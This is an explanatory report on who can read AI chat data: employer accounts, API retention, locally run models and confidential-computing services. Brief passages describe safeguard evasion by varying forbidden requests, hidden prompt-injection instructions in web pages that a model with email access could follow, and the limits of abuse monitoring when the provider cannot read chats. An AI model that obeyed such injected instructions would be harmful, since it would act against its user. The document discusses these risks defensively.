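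ConductAtlas presents this as a change to enterprise accounts, but it probably concerned ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations. The old retention wording matches what OpenAI published in June 2025 for ChatGPT Team, as Business was then called. Enterprise and Edu administrators already controlled retention at that time. In July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline* still quoted a clause for Enterprise and Edu in which the legal exception was the only one.

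OpenAI's pages partly confirm the new powers. Its notice for managed accounts, as of November 2026, lists Business among the plans whose administrators may access, export, retain and delete chats. But OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, from August, says that members' chats are not automatically visible to others and that Business workspaces have no data export. An OpenAI FAQ from June also says that administrators can't see all private chats "by default".

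These statements are compatible if OpenAI has reserved the power in its terms but hasn't given Business administrators a feature for using it. The help pages may also be out of date. An employee is safer assuming that her employer could obtain her chats, even if her manager can't open them today.

The evidence for the wider deletion exception is weaker. OpenAI uses the same wording in its developer documentation, but there it applies to API logs. The evidence for Business is ConductAtlas's copy of the old and new text.

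### Protected from the provider, exposed to the employer

Suppose the woman with the blood test asks about her ferritin in her company's Copilot account. Microsoft won't train its foundation models on the question, but somebody investigating an unrelated complaint at her company could find it in her mailbox. If the company has a retention policy or a legal hold, deleting the chat may not remove the stored copy. When several policies apply, Microsoft keeps the data for the longest period any of them sets.

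Employers have legitimate reasons to access employees' chats, such as finding out who leaked a client's file or producing records for a court. These reasons don't require letting managers browse chats out of curiosity. An organisation can limit access to a few investigators and record each search.

In Europe, the employer has to comply with the GDPR as the data controller, so the woman could send it an access request. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his messages, partly because its courts hadn't established whether he had been warned in advance. American employers generally have more freedom to monitor the systems they provide.

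Parents, as well as the school, may be able to read a student's chats with a school chatbot. In the United States, parents can generally inspect the education records of a child under 18, unless the child is already at college. Chats that a school keeps about an identifiable student could count as such records, so a student worried about something at home cannot assume that a school chatbot is confidential.

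### What an API provider stores

A developer who uses an API has a contract with the model's provider, but the people who use the developer's app usually don't. The developer and the provider may each keep logs of what those people write.

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to its documentation, OpenAI may keep them longer when the law requires it or to prevent harm. Some features also need OpenAI to store content, which it calls "application state". The main interface for generating replies stores them for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the developer deletes them, although files can have an expiry date.

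Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, and its Files API stores documents for as long as the developer chooses.

Under zero data retention, the provider's computers still process the readable text of prompts and replies but don't store it after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero retention only to business customers they approve, so an individual can't turn it on in an ordinary consumer account. Anthropic limits it to eligible APIs and certain uses of Claude Code, which excludes the ordinary Claude chat app.

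OpenAI also offers "Modified Abuse Monitoring", which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but still lets features store it. A developer who needs saved conversations might choose this option, though it is a weaker privacy commitment.

Even with zero data retention, some content can remain:

- **Stored features.** OpenAI still keeps uploaded files, saved conversations and batch jobs if the developer uses those features.
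- **Temporary copies.** OpenAI can hold a reply generated in the background for about ten minutes, and encrypted calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours.
- **Suspected child abuse images.** OpenAI keeps these for manual review.
- **Safety results and misuse.** Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results, and can store content to comply with the law or combat misuse.
- **Outside tools.** If the developer connects another company's service, that company follows its own retention policy.

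Zero data retention can still make a large difference, as it did in 2025 for the API customers who had it when a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

### New limits for the most capable models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept data from the use of its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company added on 9 November. The rule also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service.

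Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern. This is a good reason to keep the requests for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one that stores them.

Anthropic largely accepted this point in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated checks examine the data, and the customer's staff review anything the checks flag. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

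OpenAI promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes "Private Safety Processing", which looks for patterns across requests in storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, but its staff don't see the text unless the customer shares it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies, but OpenAI's developer documentation suggests they differ less than this. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It would then store their content in encrypted logs that people can't review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged content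 and have people read it.

Storing the monitoring data with the customer has drawbacks too. A bank is well placed to investigate a thief who uses its stolen password, but if the customer itself is planning an attack, sending it the flagged requests won't help, and the provider has to rely on its other checks. Employees may also have less privacy, because a company that kept no record of their prompts now has to store one.

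### One contract, three accounts

Suppose a man at a marketing agency pastes a client's contract into a chatbot on 1 March 2027 and asks, "Can they end this early?" The contract includes the client's fees and a director's home address. He could use his personal ChatGPT account, the agency's ChatGPT Enterprise account, or a contract-review app whose developer uses OpenAI's API.

| | Personal account | Company account | App built on the API |
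|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a copy | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the agency if it exports the chat | Usually the developer and its hosting company, and OpenAI for at least a short time |
| Whose terms apply | OpenAI's consumer terms | The agency's agreement with OpenAI and its internal policies | The developer's terms for the app, and OpenAI's API terms for the developer |
| May OpenAI train on it? | Yes, unless he has opted out | No, unless the agency opts in | No, unless the developer opts in |
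| Who can read it at work? | Nobody, through the account | Authorised administrators | Depends on the app |

If he deletes the chat from the personal or company account that day, OpenAI should normally erase its copy by 31 March, but an export held by the agency would remain. If he used the app, OpenAI's ordinary abuse log should also be gone by 31 March. Deleting the chat in the app, however, may not delete the developer's copy or a file the developer has stored with OpenAI.

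The personal account is the worst choice for the client. The agency can't search the account or delete the contract from it, and the employee keeps access to it if he changes jobs. He may also have broken a confidentiality clause, because the client agreed to share the contract with the agency, not with OpenAI under the terms of his personal account. The agency could find out, since Microsoft's security tools can warn or block employees who try to paste sensitive information into outside chatbots on a managed Windows computer.

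The app is harder to judge. If the developer advertises "zero data retention", the phrase may mean only that OpenAI stores nothing, and the developer could still keep the contract for years. The agency should ask how long the developer keeps its own copy, which model the app uses and whether the promise covers uploaded files. If the app switched to Fable 5.2, Anthropic might keep the text for 30 days, because the temporary exemption for internal applications doesn't automatically extend to an app's customers.

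For this contract, he should use the company account if the agency's rules and the client's terms allow it. For a question about his own health, a personal account on his own device would keep the chat away from his employer, but he would have to check the training setting himself.

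## Running a model on one's own machine

The woman with the blood test could also ask her question without using anybody's account, by running a model on her own laptop. No company would receive the text, provided she kept the program's online features off. Her laptop would need enough memory to hold the model, and the model would be weaker than the best cloud-hosted ones.

### Weights, program and chat window

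A local setup has three parts. The model's weights come in a file, usually of several gigabytes, which the user downloads once. A program loads that file and does the calculations that a provider's servers would otherwise do. A chat interface displays the conversation and usually saves it.

LM Studio, a free desktop app, runs models and provides the chat interface. Ollama also runs models, and many people use it with another developer's interface. One of these, the browser extension Ollama Client, stores chats in the browser's database. According to the *Privacy Policy* of another chat app for Ollama, messages go to whichever server the user has set, which can be their own machine or Ollama's cloud service. The chat window may look the same in both cases.

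A model's weights file holds numbers and can't open a network connection, so only the software around it can send chats anywhere. This is also true of Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which people sometimes worry will send their chats to China. That worry is fair when they use a Chinese company's website.

A local model leaves no conversation log on a company's servers, so nobody else sets a retention period, assigns reviewers or copies the chat into a training set. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats could not have covered these conversations, because OpenAI never had them. The local model doesn't learn from the chat either, since answering a question leaves its weights unchanged. The user decides how long to keep the conversation and is responsible for protecting it.

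### How much memory a model needs

The program has to hold the weights in fast memory, either the computer's main memory or the memory on a graphics card. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and the space they take is simple to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many developers publish their models at 16 bits per parameter. To fit a model on a smaller machine, people round each parameter to fewer bits, a process called quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 values, but the file also stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters, which reduces the rounding errors.

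| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Model files are somewhat larger than the number of parameters and bits per parameter imply. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced Alibaba's new model for personal devices on 4 December. The version with 35 billion parameters should take 17.5 GB at four bits, but Unsloth's guide to running it, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, lists 4-bit files of 20.5 to 24.7 GB. Such files typically keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision, which makes them larger.

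Qwen's download page for the model lists 57 billion parameters in total. The other 22 billion or so appear to be a lookup table, which the program can leave on disk and read when needed. A buyer who applied the formula to the total would overestimate the memory required.

The chat itself takes working memory too. For each token, the program stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate the whole conversation every time it adds a word. In a common design, the space per token is:

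2 × layers × heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, the program stores results from parts of the model called heads, which are grouped into layers, the successive stages of the calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, these results take 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.13 MB. A lab report of 6,000 tokens would therefore need about 0.8 GB, and a conversation that filled the model's limit of 128,000 tokens would need about 17 GB, four times as much as the 4-bit weights. Many newer designs need less, but a long chat can still use up the memory of a computer that had plenty when the chat began.

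A model that fits in memory may still be slow, because the program has to read every weight it uses from memory for each token it produces. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits requires reading about 40 GB per token. A laptop that can move 546 GB per second would then produce at most 14 tokens a second, and the article reports 8 to 12.

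Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The "A3B" in Qwen4 35B-A3B means that about three billion parameters are active at a time, so it runs much faster than an older model of the same size. The program still has to keep nearly all the others in memory, because the next token may require any of them.

### Which computers can run which models

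Many current laptops have 16 GB of memory, part of which the operating system and browser need. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model fits easily, but a 35-billion-parameter model doesn't. Unsloth suggests a smaller 4-bit version of Qwen4 for devices with 24 GB, but this leaves little more than 3 GB for the conversation and everything else. A machine with 32 GB would leave more room. In May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model and a long chat.

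The largest open-weight models are far too large for any of these. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to *The Next Web* (2026), so it would need about 500 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, links to an entry that lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need about 550 GB. Even at one bit per parameter, Ergo would need about 138 GB, more than the largest MacBook Pro has.

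Willison (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size, it needs about 1,400 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. Running a model of this size takes a server that costs far more than a personal computer.

### How far local models trail the best cloud models

The scores below come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to place older and newer models on one scale. The scores for small models are from the company's *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, and the rest are Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026. Except for Qwen4, the memory figures come from the formula and exclude the memory needed for the chat.

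| Model | Where it can run | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B | Laptop with 16 GB | 3.5 GB | 256 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | Laptop with 16 GB | 7.5 GB | 264 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Computer with 24 GB | 13 GB | 300 |
| Qwen4 35B-A3B | Computer with 32 GB | 20.5 to 24.7 GB | 300 |
| Amazon Ergo | Server | 550 GB | 323 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Server | 1,400 GB, if as large as K3 | 337 |
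| Claude Fable 5.2 | The cloud only | Not public | 368 |

The best models for an ordinary personal computer are therefore 68 points behind the best cloud-hosted one. Differences of a few points mean little, because Artificial Analysis re-estimates the scores as it adds results. For example, the small model Nanbeige4.3-33B has 306 points in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and 299 in the newer table.

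Raschka converts the gap into time by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo 177. The small models score lower than Ergo, so they must be at least about six months behind.

This fits an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that models running on a single gaming graphics card that then cost less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

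Results on a harder test suggest that the warning was justified. In August 2026, a model small enough for a laptop matched one of OpenAI's cloud models on the main Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that index with a harder version that gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The best cloud model scored 58. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on its release in November, according to Artificial Analysis, even though it shares first place among small models on the Progress Index.

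Such a drop could occur because questions from public tests ended up in training data, which raises scores without making a model more useful, or because the new tasks are hard in ways that reveal small models' weaknesses. Artificial Analysis changed the difficulty and secrecy of its tests at the same time, so its results can't separate the two explanations. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models of any size 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Someone choosing a model for a laptop should expect the larger gap.

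The scores also depend on long reasoning, which is slow on a laptop. Qwen 3.8 27B has 303 points in the older table when it reasons at length before answering, but only 262 with reasoning turned off. Its weights take up roughly 15 GB, so a laptop that moves 120 GB per second would generate about eight tokens a second, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than ten minutes. A cloud service would take much less time. Compression also lowers scores by about one to three points on the index that *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses, where the best model for a large laptop scored 47.

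The loss in quality may hardly matter for the ferritin question. The normal range is printed on the lab report, and any medical textbook covers the link between low iron and tiredness. The woman would be more likely to notice the difference if she asked about a rare drug interaction or needed hours of programming done. A small model has fewer weights to store facts in, so she would get better answers by pasting in the drug's leaflet and asking the model to explain it.

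Local models are improving quickly. The best one that fitted on a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 10 points in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 points isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. If Epoch's estimate still holds, a good personal computer should match today's best cloud models in about a year, though cloud models will also have improved by then.

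### What Ollama and LM Studio receive

Companies that make software for running models locally still receive some information from it. LM Studio (2026) promises in its desktop privacy policy, last updated on 19 October, that it never transmits messages, chat histories or documents when the model runs on the user's device. But the company receives the app's version, the operating system and the user's IP address when the app checks for updates, and anonymised search terms when the user looks for a model.

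According to Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in March, the company has no access to prompts and replies that people process locally. It may collect the app's version, the number of requests, the user's IP address and details of model downloads, so it could learn roughly how heavily someone uses the program.

Both programs also offer cloud models, so installing one doesn't make every chat local. The two companies make slightly different promises about cloud chats.

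| | Ollama (March 2026) | LM Studio (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How long it keeps cloud chats | No longer than it takes to answer | No longer than it takes to answer |
| Training on cloud chats | No | No |
| Other companies that process them | May include model providers, with no retention rule for them in the policy | Must work under zero data retention or "substantially equivalent terms" |

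LM Studio's commitment is clearer because it covers every company that handles the request. The phrase "substantially equivalent" still allows some differences, and a user can't check either company's promise from her own computer. LM Studio's cloud features work only if the user buys them and chooses to use them. A user can turn off Ollama's cloud features with the setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1, according to the app developer PocketLLM.

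Other local programs may send out more data. AnythingLLM (2025) said that its mobile app kept chats on the device by default but sent usage information unless people turned this off in the settings. Services attached to a program can also have separate policies. LM Studio has one for its online Hub, where anyone on the internet can see content that a user marks as public.

Downloading the weights also leaves a trace. The chip designer Arm's *Privacy Policy* for a chat app notes that the website Hugging Face may be able to see downloads made through the app. A user who doesn't want her own machine to make that connection can download the file on another computer and copy it over.

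### The same weights on somebody else's computer

An open-weight model is cloud-hosted when a person uses it through someone else's website. Artificial Analysis lists ten companies that offer Qwen 3.8 27B, including Nebius, DeepInfra and CoreWeave. If the woman typed her ferritin question into one of these services, that company's terms would apply, not Alibaba's.

Someone who wants to run a model on their own machine can easily choose a hosted version by accident. Qwen4's download page on Hugging Face has instructions for apps on the user's own computer alongside instructions for using the model through companies that host it. Words such as "open" and "private" on a website don't indicate where the model runs.

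A model on a rented server isn't local, because another company controls the machine even though the customer chooses the software. Some cloud services use protected hardware to limit what that company can read.

A user who connects to her home desktop from her phone is still running the model on her own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If she opens it to her home network, it requires no password by default and sends messages unencrypted. Someone else on the same Wi-Fi could use the model or read the traffic, so she should connect through a private encrypted link, such as a VPN she runs herself.

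### What remains exposed

Running the model locally removes the provider's copy of a chat but leaves the user's own.

| What is exposed | How somebody could get the text | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history on the disk | Anyone who can open her files can read it | A separate login, disk encryption and deletion |
| Synced backups | A backup service copies the history to its servers | Leaving that folder out of the backup |
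| Usage reports | The program sends details of use, or chat text if it is badly designed | Turning reports off and watching the traffic |
| Web search and other tools | The search company receives the query | Turning tools off for sensitive chats |
| Malware | It copies files or records the screen | Updates, and downloads only from official sites |
| Theft or seizure of the device | The new holder reads the disk | Disk encryption with a strong password |

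LM Studio saves conversations as readable files in the ".lmstudio" folder of the user's home directory. Ollama's command-line version keeps a history of what people type. A backup service that copies the whole home directory would upload both, and its operator might be able to read them. The original PDF may already be exposed, because the clinic probably emailed it and her email provider still has a copy.

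Web search is the easiest way to lose the privacy of a local model without noticing. If the woman turns it on and asks why she is so tired, the program might send "ferritin 9 fatigue women" to a search company, even though the model is running on her laptop. A web page can also contain hidden instructions, like those used in the attack on ChatGPT's Gmail connection, and a local model with permission to send email could follow them.

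Malware can read locally stored chats without attacking the model. A program that steals passwords can also copy the chat folder, and a malicious browser extension can read a local chat interface that runs in the browser. The weights file can itself carry malware if it is in an older format that allows code to run when the file is opened. GGUF, the format that LM Studio and many other local programs use, doesn't allow this, though a malicious file could still exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

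Disk encryption protects chat history if somebody steals a laptop that is switched off. It does little once the owner has logged in, because the computer then decrypts the files for any program she runs. A local chat can still become evidence if the police seize the device or a court orders her to hand it over.

Whether a local model is safer depends on whom the user wants to keep out. It removes the main risk for a journalist who worries about a provider's staff or a breach of its servers. But if a woman's controlling partner knows her laptop password, a temporary chat in a private browser window, which the provider erases after 30 days, could be safer for her than conversations saved in a readable file on the laptop. Spyware on the laptop would expose her conversations either way.

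### Testing a setup

A user can check most of this in about half an hour, with tools that come with the computer.

1. Disconnect the computer from the network by turning off Wi-Fi and unplugging any cable. Close the program, open it again and ask a new question. If it answers, there is a working model on the computer.
2. Reconnect and open Activity Monitor on a Mac or Resource Monitor on Windows, which show how much data each program sends. Paste in a chapter of an old novel and ask for a summary. Watch the program that runs the model and the chat interface, which may be a browser.
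3. Type a made-up word, such as "plimferrin", into a chat. Close the program and search the disk for files that contain the word. Delete the chat and search again, then look in the backups and synced folders.

An app that works offline can still send conversations to a server when it is connected. Some apps use a cloud model when they can and switch to a smaller local one when the connection fails. The user can check for this by seeing whether the app names the same model online and offline. An app could also save the text and send it once the network returns, so the user also needs to monitor its traffic after reconnecting.

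In the traffic test, the amount of data sent matters more than whether the program connects at all. A chapter of 60,000 characters is about 60 KB, and ordinary compression might reduce it to 25 KB. An update check usually sends only a few kilobytes. If the program sends 3 KB while summarising the chapter, it can't have sent the whole text in that time, though it could have sent a short extract. Encryption usually hides what was sent, but a firewall app can show which company's server received it.

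A search for the made-up word may miss a history that the program has compressed or stored in a database, but the program's documentation should give its location. Deleted text can also survive on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so it is safer to turn on disk encryption before the first sensitive chat.

The results apply only to the version she tested. As with Urban VPN's browser extension, an update can change what the program sends, for instance by adding a cloud feature or usage reports. She can repeat the test after major updates or permanently block the program's internet access with a firewall, in which case she will have to install security fixes by hand.

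## Cloud services built so that the operator cannot read the conversation

If the woman with the blood test wants a stronger model than her laptop can run, she can send her question to a cloud service that uses confidential computing. An ordinary chatbot's server decrypts her message and holds it in memory that the company's engineers could inspect. In confidential computing, the server decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the server's administrators shouldn't be able to see inside.

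Any company could claim to have such an area, so her phone needs a way to check before it sends anything.

### How a phone checks a server

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes the check in detail. Suppose she asks about her ferritin in Incognito Chat, a mode of WhatsApp's Meta AI chatbot that uses this system.

1. Before Meta puts a version of the server software into use, it records the software's fingerprint in a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole program, so changing one character of the program gives a different code.
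2. When the server starts, its AMD processor calculates the fingerprint of the software in the protected area. It signs the result, called a measurement, with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The server also checks that its Nvidia graphics chip is genuine and runs approved software.
3. Her phone connects through a relay run by a third company, currently Fastly. Fastly can see her internet address but not her question. Meta receives the encrypted request without her address.
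4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip and that the measurement matches the log. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
5. The phone and the protected area agree on a temporary key that Meta doesn't have, and the phone uses it to encrypt the question. The model answers inside the protected area, which encrypts the reply and keeps no copy once the session ends.

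This proof, called remote attestation, identifies the program a server is running but doesn't establish that the program is harmless. A program that copied every chat to Meta's advertising systems could run on a genuine AMD chip and produce a valid signature. But Meta would have to put the program's fingerprint in the log, where outsiders could notice it.

To review WhatsApp's Private Processing independently, outsiders would need to work out what Meta's program does. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found that outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's software and get the same fingerprint. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists this as an obstacle to independent review.

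The relay makes it harder to spy on a chosen person. Suppose Meta had tampered with one server in 1,000 and the system assigned each chat to a server at random. Someone who had 100 chats would reach the bad server at least once with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 10%

Meta would capture some people's chats this way, but it couldn't choose whose unless Meta and Fastly shared what they know. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the security company NCC Group identified this risk.

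Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, tested a similar design on an Nvidia H100 chip and found that the extra encryption added negligible delay for a model with about 32 billion parameters. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a provider not to offer confidential computing.

### Which requests the systems cover

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would go to Google Cloud. According to The Next Web, the rebuilt Siri handles simple tasks on the device, sends moderately complex ones to Apple's servers, and sends the hardest to Google's.

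Apple says its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is. But it said the Google Cloud version would get its full set of protections gradually over the summer, so early users had less protection than the name suggested. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple asks permission before sending data to Google Cloud in both iOS 26 and iOS 27.

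Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a system of the same name and lists two Pixel phone features that use it: Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and summaries of recordings in the Recorder app. The system doesn't cover ordinary chats in the Gemini app, which Google's reviewers may read.

Meta has used Private Processing since 2025 to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. Incognito Chat handles only text, and Meta AI does not retain the conversation after the user leaves it. Meta was still rolling out the feature in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

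Other conversations with Meta AI in WhatsApp may have no such protection, even though the app is known for end-to-end encryption. In November 2026 the Indian news outlet Madhyamam warned that not all AI chats there are end-to-end encrypted. To be protected, the woman has to start an Incognito Chat before she types her question.

Confer, an independent chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, uses confidential computing for all its chats. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, and people with the right skills can check the code on its servers. In January 2026, however, heise online could not establish which model Confer used.

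| System and date of information | What it covers | What it leaves out | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (June 2026) | Siri and other Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Requests to other companies' extensions | Published software and a test version of a server |
| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Magic Cue and Recorder summaries on Pixel phones | Ordinary Gemini chats | A technical brief and NCC Group's review |
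| Meta Private Processing (October 2026) | Incognito Chat, message summaries and writing help | Ordinary Meta AI chats | A white paper, the software log and two reviews |
| Confer (January 2026) | Its own chats | Anything the user copies elsewhere | Source code |

Apple gives outsiders the most opportunity to inspect its system, because researchers can run its server software themselves and look for faults. For Google's system, they depend more on a review by NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on that review, which excluded the phone apps and the underlying AMD platform (NCC Group, 2025).

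Apple users can turn on the "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" under Settings > Privacy & Security to see which of their requests left the device. According to Apple, the report also lists requests to extensions, which let Siri use other companies' services.

A label such as "private inference" can cover much weaker arrangements. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined an AI gateway, a server that forwards requests to models elsewhere. The hardware's proof was genuine, but it didn't cover the model's weights or the software that ran the model. It also couldn't show whether someone had added a key giving them full control of the gateway. Bednar still considered this better evidence than an ordinary service offers.

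### Protecting the model without protecting the user

AI companies have another reason to want confidential computing, which is to stop thieves from copying their models. In a white paper on the subject, Anthropic distinguishes three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the text, and the company that provides the computers.

The design uses a trusted virtual machine, a protected section of a server that runs only approved software. Anthropic could keep Claude's weights encrypted on a rented server and release the key only after the machine proved what software it was running. The cloud company's staff then couldn't copy the weights. Users' prompts could also stay encrypted until they reached the machine, so the cloud company couldn't read them either.

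Neither measure would necessarily keep Anthropic from reading the prompts. If the approved software sent a copy of each chat to Anthropic's ordinary log, Anthropic's reviewers could still read the ferritin question, even though the cloud company could not. A user who reads that a provider uses "confidential inference" therefore still needs to know who it keeps out.

Anthropic's white paper describes research and doesn't show that Claude's consumer chats work this way. Anthropic's rules for those chats allow training and safety reviews, which both need readable text. In June 2026, Perfect Forward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* listed Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI only as "likely" building them.

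### What can still go wrong

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. One was that the phone couldn't be sure the server's proof was recent, and the server could have changed since an old proof. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed the vulnerabilities that undermined WhatsApp's privacy, but concludes that protected hardware isn't "a silver bullet".

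Apple's system has had faults as well. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the software that sets up Apple's servers. A researcher used the flaw to make a test version of a server send its internal records to a machine he controlled, and Apple paid him $150,000. The flaw was in the software Apple publishes, so a server with the flaw could still have passed a phone's check that it was running that software.

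An accountants' audit is unlikely to find a mistake like this, because it mainly tests whether a company follows its procedures. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes an audit of this kind, Ernst & Young's report on the company's controls over setting up these servers. Sentry's researcher instead read the code and tried to break it, which he could do only because Apple had published the code and a way to run it.

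The chips have weaknesses too. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by attaching equipment to a server's memory, and others have inferred secrets from side effects such as timing. Meta acknowledges that AMD doesn't promise to prevent some attacks that use side effects. It also acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia chips isn't encrypted, but argues that the chips' packaging and speed make that memory hard to tap.

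Physical attacks matter more here than in most computing because the system is supposed to keep out the operator, who owns the building. A dishonest operator could send in a technician without having to get past the guards, as an outside thief would.

Users also have to trust the chip maker. If AMD's signing keys leaked, a fake server could produce a convincing proof. On Google Cloud, Apple tries to keep one company's mistake from exposing users' data. It requires proofs from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components and keeps a permanent record of every server in the system.

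Some copies of a chat never enter the protected area. Trail of Bits found that Meta's app could write sensitive details to a log on the phone, but rated the problem as minor. Siri's conversation history stays on the user's devices and in end-to-end encrypted iCloud storage, according to Tiny Core Studios (2026). Apple therefore shouldn't be able to read it, but someone with the user's unlocked phone could.

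Outside tools create further copies. Incognito Chat can search the web without revealing the user's identity to the search company, and users can turn searching off. But if the woman pasted in her whole lab report and the model included her name in a search, the query itself would identify her to the company.

The cryptographer Matthew Green raises a broader concern about Siri on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). An assistant that draws on people's email, messages and calendars handles far more than the questions they type. Protected hardware also can't control what happens to details the assistant passes on, for instance to a restaurant when it books a table.

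The company can also withdraw the protection. On 8 May 2026, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people used it. It announced Incognito Chat five days later.

### Can a provider prevent abuse it can't see?

When a provider can't read chats, its staff can't investigate a suspicious one, study how people get around its safeguards or warn the police about a threat. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta responds to this problem by running automated checks inside the protected area. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can block others. The system can also temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get past these checks, and direct a person in crisis to expert help.

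Meta doesn't learn the classifiers' results. It also hides how much data passes between the model and the classifiers, since a change in the amount could reveal a result. Staff can read an exchange only if the user sends it to Meta by reporting it.

These checks can stop a harmful reply, but they can't help when the harm becomes apparent later. If a scammer had used Incognito Chat to write the letters about a fake inheritance, Meta would have no chats to search once a victim's family complained.

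A designer could let the protected area release flagged chats to human reviewers. This would restore some of the monitoring, but when abuse is rare, even a good classifier flags more harmless chats than abusive ones, so reviewers would mostly read the conversations of innocent people. The provider could also widen the criteria for release in a later version. OpenAI's plan for businesses, in which the customer's own staff review flagged material, doesn't work for individuals because they would be reviewing their own chats.

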